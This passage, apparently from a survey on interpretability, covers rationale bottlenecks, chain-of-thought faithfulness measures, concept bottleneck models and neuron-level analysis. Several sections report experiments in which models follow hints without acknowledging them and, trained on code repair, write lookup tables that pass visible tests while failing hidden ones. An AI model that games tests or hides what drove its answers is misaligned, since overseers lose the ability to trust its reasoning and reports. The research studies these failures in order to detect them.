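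The selector can still use "Iran" by picking "disappointed" only when "Iran" also appears, and picking "movie" otherwise. Of the reviews for which the predictor receives "disappointed", 95% are negative, so it learns to treat the word as near proof of a negative review. For the review above, the model selects "disappointed" and predicts "negative". If we replaced "Iran" with "Peru", the selector would pick "movie" and the prediction could change, although the predictor never receives either country's name.

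This is the same fault as leakage in a concept value. The predictor gets more information from the word "disappointed" than a person does. A reader can test for it by changing words that the model did not select and checking whether the selection or the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose that the model first predict from the whole text, then select words as evidence for its prediction and verify them. This keeps the original model's accuracy but removes the bottleneck, because the prediction no longer comes from the selected words.

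*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model that keeps the bottleneck and adds a concept layer. The model selects passages, maps them to concepts and predicts from the concepts alone. A user can correct either the passages or the concepts. The selector still determines what the concept layer receives, so it remains useful to test the model by changing unselected words.

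### Writing a program for a solver

Another design replaces the predictor with ordinary software. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues (2023) in which a model rewrites a question in code or another formal language and a computer runs the result.

Suppose pens cost £2 for three and the question is how much 12 pens cost. The model might write:

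packs = 12 / 3  
cost = packs × 2

The solver, the software that runs the program, returns 8. It does only what the program specifies, so we know exactly how it got that answer. If we change 12 to 15, we can work out before running the program that the answer will be 10. The agreement condition therefore holds exactly, and it would still hold if the program contained rules in which one quantity's effect depended on another. A reader can follow such rules in a program, but they can't be expressed as a list of contributions.

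The program does not show why the model wrote it. Suppose the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is £10, and the model changes the second line to "cost = packs × 2.5". The solver correctly computes 10. A reader can see from the program that the answer came from a price of 2.5, but not that the model used 2.5 because of the professor's suggestion. The model could also arrive at an answer while reading the question and write a program that just prints it.

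A reader can compare the program with the question and notice that £2 has become £2.50. This can show that the translation is wrong, but not why. The reader also needs to check the variable names, because their meaning doesn't affect the solver. A lending program could store a score based on the applicant's postcode in a variable called "income" and run just as well.

Programs suit questions with a formal structure, but there is no obvious program for deciding whether a review sounds disappointed, unless one of its steps is an opaque classifier. Viteri and colleagues use natural language instead, so one method can cover a wide range of tasks.

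### Three properties of written reasoning

An ordinary language model can write reasoning and then ignore it. Each new token can draw on everything before it through attention, so the answer has access to both the reasoning and the original prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the prompt P, the reasoning C and the answer A, and define three properties that faithful reasoning needs:

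- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Completeness is the earlier screening-off condition, with text in place of concept values. The properties are independent. If a model computes a sum immediately and then writes out a correct derivation, the reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. If the answer depends on the derivation but also directly on a hint in the prompt, the reasoning is necessary but not complete.

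To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a separate language model and compute how uncertain it is about the answer. For completeness, they block the answer's attention to the prompt and measure how far the answer probabilities move. Suppose a model normally gives option B a probability of 90% and option A 10%, but gives them 20% and 80% when the prompt is blocked. The distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

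0.9 log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.65 bits.

A value this large suggests that the prompt had a strong effect outside the reasoning. To test necessity, they instead block the answer's attention to the reasoning, and in this test a large distance is the desired result. Ordinary training doesn't include runs with the prompt or the reasoning blocked, so both tests may violate the validity condition.

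Jia and colleagues therefore also use gradients, which they can compute without changing the normal run. They measure how sensitive the answer's loss is to a tiny change in each token's vector, then add up the sensitivities for each part of the text. If the totals are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer, the prompt's share is 20% and the reasoning's is 60%. A low share for the prompt counts towards completeness, and a high share for the reasoning counts towards necessity. The shares only measure the effect of tiny changes, and longer reasoning can get a larger share just because it has more tokens.

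To check the measures, they compared two models on difficult science questions with hints, using only questions where the hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, which it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is weak validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time.

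Reasoning can also have all three properties without acknowledging a hint that influenced it. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument that ends in "so the answer is B". Blocking the model's access to the prompt while it writes its answer wouldn't change the answer, because the argument alone gives B. Replacing the argument with one for A would change it. The reasoning is therefore sufficient, complete and necessary, but the reader doesn't learn about the hint, because the three properties describe how the model gets from its reasoning to its answer, and the hint influenced the reasoning itself.

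### Changing how a model learns to answer

Jia and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. They left the writing and scoring alone and tested four changes to the update:

- The update mask recomputes each response with the answer's attention to the prompt blocked, and trains that version.
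- The gradient mask keeps the normal computation but stops the training signal from passing through that attention link.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions of the reasoning contribute directly to the weight changes.
- FACT adds a small, deliberately harmful disturbance to the prompt's hidden vectors and trains the model to give good responses anyway.

Jia and colleagues first trained a small model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included them in its reasoning. All four changes made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often. This measure is generous because it counts any reasoning that includes the number, even without attributing it to the professor. In a stricter test, they changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning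 and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt's effect increasingly exceeded the reasoning's. Three of the changes kept the reasoning's effect about equal to or above the prompt's, while the fourth, FACT, helped less consistently.

In another task, models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing visible tests. They learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected result for each visible test, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The reasoning almost never showed the lookup table with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three changes, although the models still cheated.

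A third experiment trained a model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient and ordinary training produced models that followed the hints about equally often. When models trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, it appeared in their reasoning about 90% of the time by the looser measure. Under ordinary training, that rate fell over time. The two masks needed too much computation for this experiment.

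None of the four changes removes the bypass. Even the update mask blocks attention to the prompt only during weight updates. The model can still attend to the prompt when it writes its training responses, so a response that takes a shortcut can earn a high score. The prompt is also unblocked when people later use the model, and training hasn't ensured that the model will ignore it. The results show a shift towards the reasoning, which is useful for monitoring, but the training method doesn't guarantee that a particular answer came through the text.

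Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own training method in *CASE*, so they also block attention during use. Their training data pairs the same question with different arguments and answers, adds misleading hints to questions, and removes some questions. They tested the training and the blocking separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

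| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | Answer changes when only the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Blocking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

Training alone left most of the bypass in place. Blocking the question does much better on the tests, partly because the model sees little besides the answer options once dots replace its reasoning, so its answer is bound to change often. The table shows that the block works, but not that the text is a good explanation.

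Blocking also leaves a route open. The model had access to the question when it wrote its reasoning, so the hidden vectors at the reasoning's positions can contain information about the question that the words do not express, and the answer draws on those vectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count the information as part of the reasoning, but for a person who sees only the words, it is closer to a residual channel.

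Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter version that deletes the question and makes the model reread its reasoning from scratch. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 93.8%, compared with 94.4% for blocking. They prefer blocking, which also scored better on most of their faithfulness measures. But the small difference suggests that someone who needs the words themselves to be the bottleneck could use deletion without losing much accuracy, at least on easy questions.

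### Removing the question before the answer

Viteri and colleagues use the stricter design in both training and use. Their model reads a question and writes reasoning of limited length. The program then removes the question, and the same model predicts the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the reward for a piece of reasoning is

ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′),

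where π is the probability that the model in training gives the correct answer. The symbols with a prime refer to the original model, which writes its own reasoning for comparison. Reasoning earns a higher reward if it makes the correct answer more likely. An additional penalty keeps the model's writing close to the original model's.

One task was to add 15 numbers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B tended to list them and state a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time and wrote down each subtotal, which a reader can check. The next table compares this method with one that trains the model the same way but keeps the question visible.

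| Task | Before training | Answer from reasoning alone | Question still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the drop ranges from zero on two tasks to 13.2 points on MMLU. The models were small and their reasoning was at most 150 tokens long, so these figures are a poor guide to the drop for current reasoning models.

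The answer can now depend on the question only through the written reasoning, so completeness follows from the design, just as screening off does in a strict concept bottleneck. Damaging the reasoning should therefore hurt accuracy more than it does when the question stays visible. On ARC-Challenge, deletions, truncations and random changes to characters and digits reduced accuracy by 25 points more on average. The difference was only 5.3 points on GSM8K, and on addition the version with the question visible lost slightly more. Both versions copied their subtotals into the answer, so a wrong digit hurt both.

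Viteri and colleagues claim only that their design makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer, not that the reasoning mirrors how the model reached it. The model could settle on B while reading the question and then write an argument for B. It could even write little more than "the answer is B", which would still pass through the bottleneck. The researchers argue that this is unlikely on hard questions, because the model needs the extra computation that writing provides. This argument is much weaker for easy questions.

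A person may also understand every sentence of the text and still miss information that the model extracts from it. To check for this, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to three other models, including the much older and smaller GPT-2. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other models. This makes it less likely that Llama's reasoning contains a private code, but the researchers have not yet studied what people learn from the text.

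### Testing individual steps

A model may use its reasoning as a whole without using every step. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested single steps with lookup puzzles built from invented words. Suppose a prompt states that Brask's owner is Telm, Telm's city is Ovik and Quon's city is Harp, and asks for the city of Brask's owner. The model writes "Telm" as its first step and then answers "Ovik".

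The researchers run the model again with the prompt changed so that Brask's owner is Quon. Then they use activation patching, copying the activations from where the model writes "Quon" into the original run where it wrote "Telm". If the model uses the step where it names the owner, its answer should change to "Harp". Checking for this specific answer is a stricter test than checking for any change, because random damage could also change the answer.

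| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a step gives the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Editing the step's text gives the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |

For the larger model, inserting the same activations at random positions gave the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, which suggests that the method would not reach 100% even if the model used every step. The 76.9% is close to that limit. The smaller model used its steps less as the puzzles grew longer, with success falling from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six.

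Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model uses its steps, since an edited word may affect the answer when the model rereads it. The gap may also arise because a patch changes activations at only one layer, whereas an edit changes everything the model computes from the new word. The right test depends on the model's design. If the model answers after a fresh reading of its reasoning, as in Viteri and colleagues' work, editing the text directly changes the bottleneck. In an ordinary model, patching adds information about the activations behind the words.

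Puzzles of this kind may also make written steps unusually important, because each lookup starts from the result of the last. Renee Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used ordinary test questions instead. They took correct multi-step answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. It followed errors more often on tests where its original accuracy was lower (86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively).

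Changing numbers or arithmetic signs misled the model in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder multistep arithmetic task, so the kind of error does not explain the difference. Jia and Mu infer that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks. But a model could also recover from an error by using the reasoning, detecting that it contradicts the question and silently correcting it. Jia and Mu's distinction between ignoring and correcting errors depended heavily on the instructions given to the language model that judged the outputs, whereas it was much easier to establish whether the final answer was wrong.

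Both studies used small models, so their percentages should not be applied to current large ones. They do show that how much a model uses its written steps depends on the task and the model. Someone who wants to rely on written reasoning for a task should therefore test whether the model uses it on that task.

### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

Zaman and Srivastava, who distinguish incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, also tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint still affects the answer.

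The method separates two effects. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is absent but the model is given the reasoning it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. It rises to 30% with the hint and the old reasoning, and to 45% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35, so the new reasoning has a substantial effect even though it doesn't mention the hint.

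Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three datasets when the hint was a professor's suggestion. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt gave the answer as metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested answer. In another test, they took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with dots. This changed one model's answer in up to 60% of cases with the black-squares hint.

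These results suggest that not all such reasoning is post-hoc rationalisation, because some of it helped to produce the answer. The language model that checked for mentions of hints found only 31% of those that people found. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with dots and with unlearned reasoning steps on examples that contained no hint words, and reached the same conclusions.

But we would also expect an indirect effect if a hint had slanted the argument. The model might emphasise facts that favour B and omit those that favour A. The argument then helps to produce B, but the reader still doesn't know why the model argued for B. A text bottleneck does not solve this, since the hint can influence the answer through the text without being mentioned in it.

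### Descriptions written by a separate tool

Text can also serve as a bottleneck in a tool that explains a model, while the model itself stays unchanged. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built such a tool at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector from the model being explained and describes the vector in text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards a small squared difference between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ.

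The reconstructor gets all its information about a particular vector from the description. But the model being explained doesn't use the description. It continues from h, as it would without the tool. The bottleneck therefore lies between the two parts of the tool, and the description fails the nativeness condition as an explanation of the original model's output.

The researchers report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains,

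1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. The tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. A share of 0.7 does not mean that the description accounts for 70% of the reasons for an output. The missing 30% may include a small part of the vector that decides the answer, just as a small residual can decide a borderline loan application.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true statements. The descriptions often include false details about the text the original model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the passage, but there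 is no equivalent text for checking claims about what the model was planning.

They also tested whether the descriptions carried information outside their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or reordering their points reduced the explained variance only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on their meaning. The statements can still be false, because a false detail can help the reconstructor by pointing to the right general topic.

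Interventions provide evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had represented the rhyme in advance, but it does not show that the rest of the description was accurate.

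The tool is useful for finding hypotheses that researchers can test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These examples provided evidence for the explanation that the team could not have gotten from the descriptions alone.

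## Finding what a concept attribution leaves out of the cause

Suppose a bird classifier passes every check described so far. The predictor receives only concept values, each value matches its label on the test photographs, and none carries detectable extra information. For one goldfinch, the attribution lists +2.4 from "yellow breast". That number correctly describes the step from the concept values to the logit, but it leaves out why "yellow breast" had the value 0.8 and how the other concepts would have changed if the bird had been a different colour.

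### Why the concept took its value

The concept encoder can give the right value for the wrong reason, for example by detecting garden feeders instead of yellow breasts. If every yellow-breasted bird is beside a feeder and no other bird is, leakage measures don't reveal the problem, because the presence of a feeder carries exactly the same information as the true label. The mistake shows only when this pattern breaks, for example when the encoder reports a yellow breast on a crow at a feeder.

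Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether encoders use the right part of the image. The value of "tail colour", for example, should depend only on the tail, a property they call locality.

Their simplest images contained up to eight shapes at fixed positions, each a triangle or a square, and the concepts were which shape was at each position. The shapes were independent, so the encoder could not learn to predict one from the others. Encoders with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then left one shape untouched and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would move that shape's concept value as far as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer encoders. Deeper encoders were more vulnerable even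 with the same number of parameters.

This search allows images that no camera would produce, so it may violate the validity condition. A milder test is to cover part of the image and measure how much the concept value changes. The table gives the average change when the researchers covered the part showing the concept and when they covered a part showing an unrelated concept.

| Images and model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
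|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concepts proposed by a language model | 0.053 | 0.052 |

With the artificial shapes, the encoder mostly relied on the right shape, although carefully chosen changes elsewhere could override it. With birds, it hardly mattered which part the researchers covered. When they covered the tail in one photograph, the model still predicted the same tail colour. Raman and colleagues conclude that the encoder infers tail colour from the head and body. The covered areas were approximate because the bird data mark only a centre point for each part, but that alone is unlikely to make the two columns nearly equal.

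Bird data invite this shortcut because the features of a species occur together. Suppose s clues from other concepts each predict tail colour with an error of at most α, and each clue applies to at least a share β of the birds. Raman and colleagues show that an encoder can then predict tail colour from the clues alone, with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them applies. With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the limit is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.05, so the encoder could get tail colour right for 95% of birds without using any pixels from the tail.

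If correlated labels cause the problem, data with less correlated labels should reduce it. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this with images of three playing cards. Each concept was a card, such as the four of clubs, and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version, the cards were drawn at random. In another, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the two of hearts and the four of hearts always appeared together.

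They used attribution maps to find which pixels had raised each concept value. With random cards, the correct card usually received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance. In an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it received 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. When the hands were fixed, most concepts no longer pointed to the correct card. The four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand, was an exception.

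Chest X-rays gave a less clear result. The researchers trained on labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. When each image had its own labels, the maps at least differed between concepts, and some matched areas that radiologists had outlined. But even in the best averages, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines. When the researchers kept only images with the same set of labels, the maps for all the concepts highlighted similar areas.

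The X-ray result also depends on Guided Grad-CAM, an attribution method that failed the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. I trust the card experiment more because changing the data had such a large effect on the maps.

Raman and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on more combinations of concepts. They compared pairs of images with the same true value for a concept, and the largest difference in the predicted value shrank as the number of combinations increased.

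A builder can collect images with unusual combinations of concepts, label each image separately, and test the encoder by changing one thing at a time. To find out whether "yellow breast" depends on feeders, the builder can paste a feeder beside some crows and see whether the concept's value rises.

To learn why "tennis" was active, we can run a similar test on words, masking one at a time and recording the activation of "tennis". This is simpler than integrated gradients, which Madsen and colleagues use to trace Steerling-8B's output back to its input. That method moves in small steps from the vector for a masked token to the vector for the actual word, and averages the output's sensitivity along the way. The resulting scores explain the output's logit, not the concept's activation. In addition, the model receives either a mask or a word in training, never a vector between them. Only the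 ends of the path therefore clearly satisfy the validity condition, although Madsen and colleagues argue that training covers the states along it.

### Direct and total effects

A concept attribution holds the other concept values fixed, but a change in the input often alters several at once. Suppose "yellow body" adds 0.5 to the goldfinch logit and "yellow crown" adds 0.7. If we switch on "yellow body" inside the model, the logit rises by 0.5. If we instead replace the photograph with one of a bird that is yellow all over, the encoder switches on both concepts and the logit rises by 1.2.

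The 0.5 is the direct effect of "yellow body", and the 1.2 is its total effect, which includes the 0.7 from the change in "yellow crown". If a yellow crown accompanies a yellow body only 60% of the time, the average total effect is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.92. The total effect also depends on how we change the input. If we retouched a photograph to show a yellow body and a brown crown, the total effect would be 0.5.

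In some models, correcting one concept also changes related ones. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), the encoder predicts a joint normal distribution for the concept scores. When someone corrects one concept, the model updates the scores of the others by multiplying the change by a ratio of covariance to variance, the same rule that Marcou and colleagues apply to the residual. Suppose the ratio is 0.6 and a correction raises the score for "yellow body" from −1 to 2. The score for "yellow crown" then rises by 1.8, say from −0.8 to 1.0, which raises its probability from 31% to 73%. Since "yellow crown" has a weight of 0.7, this adds about 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.29 to the expected logit on top of the direct effect of "yellow body", and a reader who knows only the weights would miss this addition.

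With this design, people need to correct fewer concepts. On the bird data, accuracy was 69.9% before any correction, compared with 67.7% for a similar model that treats concepts as independent, and it rose faster as the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first. These corrections came from the dataset's labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that people are not always right, and in this design a mistaken correction would spread to related concepts too. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the same mechanism to an already trained concept bottleneck model.

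The covariance describes which concepts occur together in the data, not which ones cause others. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives the example of earrings and necklaces. People who wear one often wear the other because both are common when people dress up, not because wearing earrings causes them to wear a necklace.

Park's model sorts inputs into hidden types, such as "dressed up", and treats the concepts as independent within each type. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are dressed up. Of these, 80% wear earrings and 70% wear a necklace, compared with 20% and 10% of the others. The chance that a random person wears a necklace is 40%. If a user confirms that someone wears earrings, the probability that this person is dressed up rises to 80%, and the probability of a necklace to

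0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%.

If we gave earrings to people at random, the share with a necklace would stay at 40%. The model's update is a correct inference from new evidence, but it doesn't predict the effect of an action. Papers on concept bottlenecks, including Park's, call both interventions, which makes them easy to confuse. The method works well for improving predictions. It reached 72.4% on the birds, against 69.9% for Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model in the same comparison, and Park reports that its corrections were the most effective on all four datasets tested.

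### What a causal graph among concepts describes

Other models arrange the concepts in a graph, with arrows from each concept to those it influences. If a user sets one concept, only the concepts downstream of it change. Dominici and colleagues proposed causal concept graph models of this kind in 2024.

The arrows in a causal graph may describe the model or the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure also matches the world. In the paper's example, a model predicts an outcome P from two concepts, N and C, although C and P are independent in reality. A graph with arrows from N and C to P describes the model correctly but not the world.

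An arrow in the model's graph can also point the wrong way. If a model computes the severity of arthritis from swelling, the arrow runs from swelling to severity, although in the patient the arthritis causes the swelling.

| Structure among the concepts | What it describes | What happens when we set one concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The others stay the same |
| Covariance or hidden types | Which concepts occur together in the data | The others change as they would on new evidence |
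| Graph of the model's own computation | The network | Concepts downstream in the model change |
| Graph of real causes | The world, if the graph is right | Concepts change as they would after a real action |

Advising someone on what to change requires a graph of real-world causes. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that a longer tenancy would have added 0.5 to the logit. Staying at the same address for two more years might mean turning down a better-paid job in another city, which would lower the income value. The attribution is correct about the model, but the applicant needs to know how tenancy and income affect each other outside it.

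Data alone often can't provide such a graph. The correlation between a yellow body and a yellow crown is the same whether one causes the other or the bird's genes cause both. A builder who claims that a graph describes the world needs experiments or outside knowledge to support its arrows.

### Concepts in generated text

A language model adds another indirect effect, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for later tokens. Suppose a model is choosing between "racket", with a logit of 3.0, and "bat", with a logit of 2.5, so "racket" has a probability of about 62%. If the concept "tennis" contributed 1.2 to the logit for "racket" and nothing to the logit for "bat", removing it lowers the probability of "racket" to about 33%. The attribution exactly predicts this change in the current token's probability.

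If removing the concept "tennis" makes the model write "bat" instead of "racket", the next sentence may be about cricket. The removal then changes every word in that sentence, even though "tennis" might have contributed directly to none of them. In the original text, a later word such as "strings" might get most of its logit from the concept "sports equipment", which was active because the text already contained "racket".

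For a longer passage, Madsen and colleagues add up a concept's contributions to every token Steerling wrote. If "tennis" contributed 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to three tokens, its total is 1.9. This total measures how much the concept supported those tokens when the model chose them, but it can't show what the model would have written without the concept.

To measure the total effect, we have to generate the text again with the concept switched off throughout. Generation usually involves chance, so we need many samples with and without the concept, and an outcome to compare, such as how often the text recommends a product. Switching the concept off inside the concept module limits the change to the part of the model that the attribution describes, whereas Steerling's steering also changes earlier layers.

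### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Two networks can give the same outputs for different reasons. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with nearly identical accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. They add, citing Méloux and colleagues (2025), that attributions made after training are not identifiable, meaning the evidence does not single out one correct answer.

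The proposed remedy is to fix the list of concepts, the meaning of a missing word and the formula for contributions before training. Explanations from different training runs then use the same terms, which makes them easier to compare. But the runs may still compute their concepts differently. One encoder could detect "yellow breast" from the bird's feathers and another from bird feeders, and both explanations could show a contribution of +2.4.

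Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. Here, an explanation is a causal model with a few variables and rules, in which each variable is matched to a part of the network. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

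Suppose a lender's network approves applicants who have enough income, a long tenancy and a clean payment record. Its unit h₁ is on if income and tenancy are both satisfactory, and its unit h₂ is on if tenancy and payments are both satisfactory. The network approves if both units are on. Someone proposes a simpler explanation, in which the network first combines income and tenancy into one judgement, held in h₁, and then checks the payment record.

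This explanation gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. To test the mechanism, we use an interchange intervention. We run the network on one applicant, replace h₁ with its value from a second applicant, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

| First applicant: income, tenancy, payments | Second applicant | Explanation predicts | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
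| good, good, good | bad, good, good | refuse | refuse |
| good, bad, good | good, good, bad | approve | refuse |

In the second row, the explanation combines a good judgement on income and tenancy with a clean payment record, so it predicts approval. But h₂ still reflects the first applicant's short tenancy, and the network refuses. The explanation is wrong about the mechanism, although its decisions are always right. We would have missed this if we had tested only swaps into the first kind of applicant.

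With a linear predictor, concept attributions already match the effects of editing concept values exactly, so the harder test for a concept bottleneck is inside the encoder. To test the claim that "yellow breast" depends on the colour of the breast and not on the feeder, we first have to find which activations represent each. We then run the encoder on a photograph of a goldfinch and replace its breast-colour activations with those from a photograph of a crow. The concept value should fall to its level for a black-breasted bird. Replacing only the feeder activations should leave it unchanged. We need to repeat this with many pairs of photographs, including pairs where the two changes would have opposite effects.

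Passing these tests would be strong evidence for an explanation, but wouldn't guarantee that it is the only one that fits. Copying activations can put the network in states that never occur in training. A very flexible search for the matching part of the network can also find a match by fitting the test examples. Builders should choose the matching activations with one set of photographs, test them on another, and try rival explanations on the same swaps.

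### Reading the neurons instead

A competing approach uses no bottleneck and interprets an ordinary network directly through its neurons. In a language model, each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the hidden vector. Anthropic (2023) had judged that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many seem to respond to unrelated things. That view encouraged the use of sparse autoencoders.

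In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which considered each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

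*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though that comparison is fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced them with activations simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

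Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also in texts about the Gospel writer, though these inputs seem unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John", so a description of the inputs alone can miss what a neuron does.

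An explanation can be long even when each neuron in it is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person can read five concepts, or even Steerling's 32 named ones, but not hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions for each token.

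Neurons satisfy nativeness because the network already computes with them. But people name them only after training, so every description has to be tested, and the effect of changing one neuron depends on the layers after it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who needs a dependable value for a known concept therefore still has a reason to train a classifier.

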